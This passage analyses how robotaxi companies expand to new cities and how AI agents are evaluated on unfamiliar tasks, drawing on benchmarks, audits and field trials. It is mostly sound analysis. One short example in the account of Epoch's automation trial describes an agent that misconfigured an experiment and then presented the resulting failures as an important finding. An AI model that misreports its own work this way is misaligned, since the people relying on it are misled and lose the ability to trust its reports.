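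The intervals in the table probably make expansion look easier than it will be elsewhere, because Waymo chose the order of the cities. Eight of the ten areas that gained public riders in 2026 rarely have snow on the ground. Denver, the most important exception, took its first riders at the same time as San Diego and Tampa but was still admitting people by invitation after those two had opened to everyone. The coming winter may be the reason, though it wouldn't explain why Las Vegas is also still by invitation. Until Denver has been through a winter, the three-month figure is a fair guide to other warm American cities but not to snowy ones such as Minneapolis.

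### What changed after Chandler

Waymo launched its Chandler service with a different system from the one it later used in San Francisco. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that the Chandler service used the fourth generation of Waymo's technology, in minivans, in an operating domain of "medium, low-complexity". Waymo wanted to learn the whole business in one place, including how to evaluate the cars, run them around the clock and respond to customers.

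For the fifth generation, the company tried to expand the domain greatly in one step. It collected data in many states and chose to deploy in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. The fourth generation had relied on many small machine-learning models, while the fifth was built around larger AI models. Dolgov called this "the big discontinuous jump".

Waymo therefore spent much of the time between Chandler and San Francisco building a new system. Even a perfect measurement of the Chandler minivans' reliability in 2020 would have revealed little about San Francisco, because Waymo never used those minivans to run a service there. The company's experience of running a service did carry over.

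Waymo changed its data, models and sensors together, so it is unclear from its record which change mattered most. Dolgov gives most of the credit to software and AI. The sixth generation is a cleaner test of the software, because the sensors and vehicle changed while the software stayed "pretty much the same". In March 2026, Dolgov said the new vehicle, the Ojai, would open to the public that year, and public rides began in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in August. This is useful evidence that the software can transfer to different sensors and a different vehicle, though only on familiar streets.

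In each new city, Waymo now compares the cars' driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and retrains the system where necessary. It then checks the result in simulation and on the road. The company says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". It gives no numbers, but the shrinking intervals fit the claim. The intervals would also shrink if Waymo had become better at opening depots, hiring staff and training local fire crews. Dolgov says launching now takes drastically fewer manual steps than five years ago. Anyone estimating how much work it takes to adapt the system to a new city would want the engineering hours reported separately.

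### London and winter

Dolgov told Collison that Waymo has to collect local data, adapt its San Francisco system and validate it before it can drive in London. He was optimistic about differences such as unfamiliar road signs, because the general knowledge in vision-language models helps with them, and he reported strong results with few or no local examples.

Winter was his main example of what transfers badly, because it affects the hardware and the car's motion control as well as the AI. General knowledge helps a machine recognise an unfamiliar sign, but the sensors still need heating and the motion control still has to account for how the car's wheels behave on ice.

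According to Waymo's *From the road* (2025), the company planned to arrive in Denver in autumn 2025 with a mix of fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, and the sixth generation drew on years of winter testing in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo's first winter with paying riders in Denver comes about a year after the cars arrived.

Dolgov also said in March that Waymo planned to start operating in London and Tokyo during 2026. The company now gives 2027 as the date for service in Tokyo and no date for London. He may have meant driverless testing rather than public service, so Waymo hasn't necessarily missed a target. But a forecaster can misread a word like "operating", which covers at least three of the four steps in the table.

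### Faults that came to light during expansion

Waymo's safety figures did not get worse as it added cities. In late 2025 it reported 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers, a reduction of about 91%. In September 2026, with 14 cities, it reported a 94% reduction in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The company calculated these figures itself, and they are averages over all its driving, most of which still took place in the older cities. A new city could therefore have a much worse record without noticeably changing the average. The faults that came to light mostly involved situations that are rare on any one trip, and few caused injuries.

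**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, news media reported that a Waymo car had driven around one in Atlanta. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then carry on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than people in this situation. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

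Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported. In the 12 January case, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. The assistant gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Investigators later added a 25 March incident to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

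An old fault can come to light in a new city simply because someone there is measuring it. This fault may well be older than the service in Atlanta and Austin, since Phoenix and San Francisco also have school buses. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the school district counted the cars they recorded.

**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, eight weeks after Waymo's first public rides in San Antonio, floodwater swept one of its empty cars into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross but had driven on at reduced speed. The flood exposed a fault across the fleet, and Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person.

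The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May. Shrinking the operating domain was a quick and sensible temporary remedy, but it keeps the cars out of a situation they still may not be able to handle. A log kept after April would therefore show fewer failures in floods even if the cars had become no better at handling them.

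**Freeways.** Dolgov disagreed with Collison's suggestion that highway driving was "all nailed". He said that little happens on a freeway most of the time, but that the rare events are complicated and their consequences much more severe at speed. Waymo had begun freeway rides for selected passengers in November 2025. It paused them from May to July 2026 after cars entered construction zones.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared clip in which a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, where officers hold back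 all the lanes. The DMV said the problem had persisted despite corrections made in the spring. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars sent requests for help at about the same time, a problem caused by the size of the fleet. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but a flood or an earthquake could still cause a similar surge.

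Waymo's first fixes for school buses and construction zones did not end the failures, and the company could not easily have known that in advance. Suppose a car fails at one stopped bus in 200. To be 95% confident that a fix has brought the rate below that, Waymo would need about 600 encounters in a row without a failure. It can run many of these in simulation or on a closed course, but the results are reliable only if the test buses are like real ones. Forecasters should treat a newly announced fix for a rare fault as promising but unproven.

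### Cruise

Cruise showed that a company can launch in new cities quickly without its system being ready for them. It began offering driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in early 2022. That September it said it would reach Phoenix and Austin within about 90 days, and it did. More cities followed in 2023. In August of that year, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the California DMV had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet during the agency's investigation.

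On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misread the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and it was dangerous here only because a person was under the car. Such an event will almost never occur during a pilot.

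The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The agency said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation in every city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to scale the business and the growing competition.

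The crash happened in Cruise's home city, where it had the most experience, so a failure of the technology to transfer is too simple an explanation. The quick launches in Phoenix and Austin had looked like evidence of maturity, but they showed only that Cruise could prepare maps and cars in three months. Waymo's launches in 2026 are even quicker. They deserve more confidence mainly because Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver before it made them, whereas Cruise had not yet reached its first million when it entered Phoenix and Austin.

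### Tesla

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. A month later, Musk told investors that the service could reach half the US population by the end of the year if regulators approved. At the end of 2025, it operated in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and public riders still had a Tesla employee in the car.

Expansion in 2026 was much faster. Tesla started removing the monitors in Austin in January. By November it had driverless cars in eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. A person still supervised its cars in the Bay Area. Unsupervised driving passed 3.3 million miles in October, up from 380,000 in July.

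Tesla therefore went from its first rides without a monitor to eight cities in about ten months, whereas Waymo took eight years to reach outside riders in four cities. The comparison somewhat overstates Tesla's achievement, because Tesla started when far better AI models were available and after Waymo had shown regulators and the public that such a service was possible. Ten months is still impressive, and a forecast based on Waymo's history that a second company would also need most of a decade would have been wrong.

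The amount of driving remains small compared with that of Waymo's fleet, which covers more than 3.3 million miles a week. The 24 crashes without a monitor by the end of September include minor ones and some that were probably other drivers' fault. The record shows that the cars can complete ordinary trips in several cities, but it is still too short to support many conclusions about serious injuries.

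Tesla also still draws a boundary around each city's service. Its whole Houston area was about 250 square miles in late October, Lambert reports, roughly what Waymo added that week. These boundaries are some evidence that the cars can't drive equally well everywhere, but not proof, because any taxi service has to keep its cars near its passengers, chargers and cleaners. The areas just outside the boundary are a better clue. If Tesla leaves out a busy district with many customers but includes quieter suburbs further away, the reason is probably technical.

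### Aurora's trucks and WeRide abroad

Aurora expands by route, so its trucks have a much narrower operating domain than a driverless taxi. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso in the autumn. Mileage on a repeated route is weak evidence of how the system will perform on the next one. Adding night driving is better evidence, because it changed the conditions on the same road.

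Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora said its system didn't need the observer, who would not operate the truck. Anyone judging progress only by whether the cab was empty would have recorded a technical setback.

WeRide, a Guangzhou company founded in 2017, has had vehicles in more than 60 cities in 13 countries and holds driverless permits in nine of those countries. These totals include minibuses and street sweepers, and many of the vehicles have had staff aboard. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide's robotaxis began carrying passengers with safety operators in late 2021, and a commercial service without them started in November 2025. That four-year gap was longer than the one between the same two steps in Phoenix. It suggests that the number of cities where a company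 has vehicles can be much higher than the number where its cars operate without staff aboard.

### Whether end-to-end learning removes local work

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands, with every stage in between learned from examples. Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi build such systems. Their supporters argue that most city-by-city work comes from the detailed maps and hand-written rules of older systems, and that a network trained on driving in many places has no such maps or rules to replace in a new city. They also expect the network to improve everywhere when it is trained on more data, as language models did.

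The evidence for this is better than Waymo's early history suggests. Wayve reported in 2025 that it had adapted its British-developed system to American roads in eight weeks, with about 500 hours of additional American data. Löwens and colleagues' camera-based model performed no worse in Pittsburgh when they removed that city from its training data. Tesla's expansion to eight cities in ten months also supports the claim. Waymo's own record partly supports it too, since its expansion sped up after it replaced many small models with larger ones and trained on data from across the country. Dolgov reported good results with few local examples, as Wayve's supporters would predict.

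But these results mostly concern ordinary driving, and Wayve's tests had a safety driver at the wheel. At 20 mph, 500 hours of driving covers about 10,000 miles. Even a test of that length with no failures would show only that the system probably fails less than once in 3,300 miles. That would be excellent for driver assistance but nowhere near good enough for a driverless taxi.

Waymo replied in August 2026, in its ten lessons and in an interview with Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. Thirumalai said that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He argued that large AI models still make things up, and that a car cannot try again after an error.

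Waymo adds a separate safety system that checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. This system can block a path that risks a collision. Waymo also argues for using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) alongside cameras, because they keep working in conditions where cameras work poorly, such as darkness or dense fog.

Dolgov gave a further reason in March, which concerns testing more than driving. A company needs to run its system through enormous numbers of simulated situations. If the system accepts only raw sensor data, the simulator has to generate every pixel, which is slow and expensive. If the system also represents the world as objects, lanes, signs and speed limits, engineers can simulate just those much of the time, and can specify what counts as good behaviour. He still described Waymo's system as end-to-end, with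 this structure added.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Both train large networks on driving from many places, but they disagree about how much to add around the network and how many kinds of sensor to fit. These choices have little effect on how fast a company can get a car driving acceptably in a new city, and matter more for how it detects and prevents a failure that happens once in millions of miles.

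Waymo stands to gain from its answer. Axios points out that the standards it wants regulators and rivals to adopt favour a company with years of testing. Thirumalai said the post was meant to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. The post gives no failure rates for the end-to-end systems Waymo tried, so outsiders cannot check how far short they fell or whether newer ones would do better.

Waymo's own incidents also support its argument only in part. In San Antonio the car detected the water and drove on. In Austin cars stopped for buses and then left. More sensors would not have prevented either failure, because the cars had the information and responded to it badly. The separate safety system did not prevent them either. The incidents suggest that Waymo's additions protect more reliably against collisions than against misjudging an unusual situation, where a more capable general model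 might help more. They do not show that a camera-only network would have done better.

Tesla or Wayve could do much to settle the question by publishing failures per mile for driverless cars in a city that supplied none of their training data. Neither has a long driverless record in such a city yet.

### Permits, vehicles and money

A pilot may stay in one place for reasons other than its software. The table sorts some of the delays by immediate cause.

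| Delay | Immediate cause | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo from Chandler to San Francisco, 2020–24 | A new generation of the system, then California permits | Engineering first, then approval |
| Waymo in San Diego, summer 2026 | Final state approval | A faster permit |
| Waymo on freeways, from November 2026 | A DMV order after repeated entries into construction zones | Better driving around closures |
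| Tesla in the Bay Area | A person must supervise | A driverless permit, and the evidence it requires |
| Aurora's observer, 2025 | The truck maker's request | The manufacturer's agreement |
| Waymo in remote areas | Too few trips per car | Cheaper cars, or privately owned ones |

One way to tell whether permits or technology are delaying a launch is to check whether the same system already runs without a driver under similar conditions elsewhere. When Waymo was waiting to open in San Diego, it had been carrying passengers in Los Angeles for well over a year. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (Aere, 2026) reports that the company received its final approval in August. Waymo took its first public riders within about two weeks of that approval, so almost none of the final wait was technical.

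The test is less conclusive for Tesla. Its cars drive unsupervised in Texas and Florida, so the person at the wheel in California is there at least partly for legal reasons. But California requires more evidence before it grants a permit, and Tesla may be unable to meet that standard or may not have tried. The freeway ban also combines legal and technical limits, since a regulator imposed it but will probably keep it until the driving improves.

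A shortage of vehicles can limit expansion even when the software is ready and the company has a permit. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026 came from about 3,000 cars, or roughly 24 rides per car per day, so it had few idle cars to send to a new city. It ordered 3,500 of its fifth-generation Jaguars, and the last of them enter service this year. Further growth depends on how fast the Ojai and later models arrive. Dolgov said the new sensors and computers cost a fraction of what the previous set did, which should make expansion less expensive and help Waymo add more cars.

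A company can keep working on the remaining faults only while it has funding. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, most of it from its parent company, Alphabet. General Motors had stopped funding Cruise 14 months earlier. Dolgov expects Waymo's technology to reach every American address eventually, but not as a taxi service everywhere, because a car waiting for passengers in a remote part of Alaska would earn almost nothing. Such a place could have no robotaxis in 2030 even if the cars were able to drive there well.

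## Testing AI agents on tasks they were not prepared for

A company can test an AI agent on a new kind of work in an afternoon, while a robotaxi company may need months to find out how its cars perform in a new city. Researchers have published many such tests of agents, and the results can seem contradictory. An agent that answers research-level physics questions almost without error may still produce office work that a manager would send back. Sorting the tests by what they change resolves much of the apparent contradiction.

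| Test | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of known tasks | Whether the agent depends on details that should not matter | The alteration may make the task harder, or the testers may keep only questions that caused failures |
| New tasks of the same kind | Whether a good score came from remembered answers | The new tasks may be harder, or the grading may be faulty |
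| Other fields of work | How far ability extends beyond the fields developers concentrate on | The agent's tools may not suit the new field |
| Real paid work | Whether a customer would accept the result | Many causes of failure are mixed together, and samples are small |

### Altered versions of known tasks

The smallest change a tester can make is to vary the details of the same task, as the Princeton researchers did when they reworded instructions. In November, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Humanity’s First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google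 DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right on every repeated try and close variation, their average fell to 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Most of that fall comes from how the stricter score is calculated, not from a failure to transfer. The score is a form of pass^4, which requires four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will manage that only 89% of the time, even if the variations make no difference to it. The five best models also answered every family correctly at least once in four tries, so they had the necessary ability but used it inconsistently, which is a problem of reliability more than of transfer.

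Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. An agent that reads invoices as electronic text may therefore do much worse with photographs of the same invoices, so a company should test the two formats separately.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to look for weak points, but a company can't use the resulting failure rate to predict how often an agent will fail on the company's easy tasks, most of which would not have qualified for the exam.

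### New tasks of the same kind

A model can do well on a published benchmark because its training data included the answers. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to this problem. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best known of them, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see, but the original programmers' solutions are on the internet, where most training data come from.

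OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company had found leaked answers and design faults in SWE-bench Verified and had advised developers to use a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks drawn from both public and private code. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. Its automated review, which a researcher checked, marked 200 of the tasks as broken, while experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after finding that some tests required details the instructions never mentioned and others were loose enough to pass incomplete solutions.

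A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the audit's lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, at least 105 were. The model may have passed these because of a loose test, by guessing an unstated requirement or by remembering the original code, and we can't tell which from the score. But broken tasks cannot explain the whole improvement. Even if all 249 had changed from failures to passes, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points gained.

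New or private tasks remove most of the risk of leaks, but if an agent scores 80% on public tasks and 60% on new ones, the new ones may be harder. The tester needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model, such as how long skilled people take to complete each task. If the agent still scores lower on new tasks than on public tasks that take people equally long, that is better evidence that the public score was inflated.

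The strongest recent result on new tasks comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested five ready-made agents on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The agents received no hints and attempted the problems once with web search and once without it.

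| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a small part of the collection, so the answers are impressive evidence of breadth as well as accuracy.

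Some of the weaker agents' mistakes were clear failures of transfer. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM found the paper but used its formulas unchanged, while GPT-6 Astra adapted them. Claude Opus 5.5 made a related mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a published paper although the question specified different data. Web access usually helps, but Claude got this problem right when it had none.

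The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, initially seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved correctly. The specialists who set those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the agent's only failure was a problem that no agent solved.

The result has limits. Each agent attempted the set only once, and one failure in 50 gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate. Some of the specialists had used AI while preparing their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks. They also say the problems require a physicist to extend a known result with known techniques. In their experience, current agents are much worse at choosing an interesting problem, or at changing direction when the original problem proves too hard.

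Agents did nearly as well without web search as with it, which the researchers attribute to models having memorised much of the physics literature. Although nobody had prepared GPT-6 Astra for these 50 problems, its training had prepared it very well for the field. A general model has an advantage over a narrow system wherever the methods it needs are in print. Its training probably covered German tax law, for example, but can't have covered the German subsidiary's habit of always booking freight charges under an odd heading, because nobody ever published that.

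### Code that passes and code that people accept

A test can also be new, private and fair in difficulty but still measure the wrong thing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, examined this in software. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, from three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by agents, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests.

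The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of the agents' changes that reviewers approved was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so about a third of that gap came from reviewers being strict or inconsistent with everyone.

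Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the objections, and does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability. Still, a pass rate on automated tests overstates how much work an agent can finish without a reviewer.

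The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so the gap may well be smaller for current models. METR found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

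Faults of this kind are common. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported on eight more benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Other fields of work

Comparing an agent's ability in software with its ability in, say, office work requires a common scale. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, the agent makes six attempts at each, and METR fits a curve:

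P = 1 / (1 + e^(β × log₂(t/h)))

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

An agent with a two-hour horizon by this definition fails half of its two-hour tasks. The formula gives it a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. That last figure extrapolates well beyond METR's measurements, but it suggests how far an agent with a long horizon can be from dependable.

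Estimates of the horizon are uncertain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Such ranges are wide partly because there are too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the lengths at which the best models improved during 2025. METR has since enlarged the set, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

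METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when operating web pages and desktop programs. A model that could complete 90-minute programming tasks half the time could thus complete only one- or two-minute website tasks at the same rate.

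The tools probably caused some of that difference. OSWorld, a test of desktop work, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. That explanation works less well for the web test, WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

WebArena also uses copies of websites that stay the same from one run to the next. Live sites change their layouts, put up notices and block automated visitors, so an agent is likely to do worse on them. But a failure on a live site can also mean that the right answer has changed since the tester wrote it down. To find out which happened, a company can run the same tasks on the live site and on a saved copy, and have a person try the ones that fail only on the live site.

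These comparisons date from early 2025, so the horizons they report are certainly out of date. At that time, horizons in computer use were roughly two years behind those in software and growing about as fast. If they have kept doubling about every four months, they are now more than 30 times longer. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing, though horizons in self-driving doubled only about every 20 months.

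Most of METR's tasks are tidy as well as technical, with complete instructions and results that a computer can check. In its original paper of March 2025, METR scored the longer tasks for 16 properties that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change during the work. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved over time at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones.

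This is encouraging because it suggests that messiness delays agents but doesn't stop them. But hardly any of the tasks were as messy as ordinary professional work, so the study provides little evidence about tasks with messiness scores of 9 or above. An agent could improve steadily on slightly messy tasks and still make no progress on the messiest ones.

### Language models as robot controllers

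Controlling a robot's body is very different from writing text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

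GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra's result is strong evidence of broad transfer, because a model sold for text and programming learned ten physical tasks from five practice runs each and then did most of them in rooms it had not seen.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success varied greatly from task to task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing the piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, which gave it 30 of its 61 successes. In the laundry task, no model finished with any items in the washing machine. In the dishwasher task, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts across all the models. Astra's 61% average is therefore almost useless for predicting its success on an eleventh task. A forecaster would do better to ask whether the new task is more like the ones it succeeded at or the ones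 it failed.

Robot tests also show how much a result can depend on the scaffold. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. A tester who tried only direct control would have concluded that the models couldn't do the tasks.

A second simulated contest, RoboColiseum, compared four general models with a specialised robot controller. According to the Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from 华尔街见闻, the general models followed instructions and understood space better, while the specialised controller was better at opening doors, pouring and similar handling. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the researchers told it to hold the handles. In another trial, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four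 layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. Visual noise or a partly blocked lens lowered every model's score.

### Real paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project took a professional about 25 hours. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

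The best published rate is 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The 95% range for that rate is about 12% to 21%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

A poor scaffold probably doesn't explain the low rates. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it. The researchers found that this improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

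The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which they adjusted to match people's verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the design file to notice this, and AI judges are often poor at operating such software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether one is good enough.

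Success in the index did not fall as projects got longer, which conflicts with the assumption behind time horizons that longer tasks are harder for agents. Agents took minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional does quickly. Time horizons therefore seem useful within a field such as software, where longer tasks are usually harder, but unreliable for a mixture of jobs.

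Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone else has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and collected the files.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested work with more of that context by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

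A programmer could have corrected the setting in seconds, but only after someone noticed it was wrong. So an agent that meets 65% of the requirements can save much less than 65% of the work. If a person has to check everything to find the faults, the agent saves only the difference between doing the work and checking it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

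### Finding out why a score fell

An agent can do worse in a new setting for four common reasons other than a loss of ability, and a company can check for each.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The old score included leaked answers | Run new tasks from the old setting; if the score falls there too, it was inflated |
| The new tasks are harder | Have skilled people do a sample from each setting, and compare their times and errors |
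| The grading is faulty | Have an expert review some of the successes as well as the failures, without knowing who did the work |
| The scaffold fits badly | Supply the missing tool, instruction or record, then run the failed tasks again |
| The agent has lost ability | Look at what remains after the other checks |

The invoice agent succeeded on 95% of invoices in its pilot and 80% at the German subsidiary. Missing supplier rules, which are part of the scaffold, explained about 7 of the 15 points lost. Suppose an accountant reviews the other failures and finds that on 3 invoices in every 100, the agent's entry was correct and the subsidiary's old records were wrong. On another 2, the invoice was so unclear that experienced clerks also made mistakes. The agent lost the remaining 3 points because it was worse at processing the subsidiary's invoices.

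The accountant should review a sample from the pilot in the same way, since wrong records may have raised or lowered that score too. The causes can also overlap. For example, a better instruction might help the agent with an unclear invoice, so the order of the checks would affect how many points each cause receives. The breakdown is still worth making because the remedies differ. The company can write supplier rules in a week, but may have to wait for a better model to recover the last 3 points.

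Reviewers often check only the failures, which biases the result. The physicists rechecked their solutions when a strong agent disagreed with them, but had much less reason to when it agreed. This was fairly safe because the answers were long and numerical, and an agent is unlikely to get such an answer wrong in exactly the same way as a specialist. With a report or a design, a reviewer who checks only the failures will catch work that was wrongly failed but miss work that was wrongly passed.

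### Gaps that have narrowed

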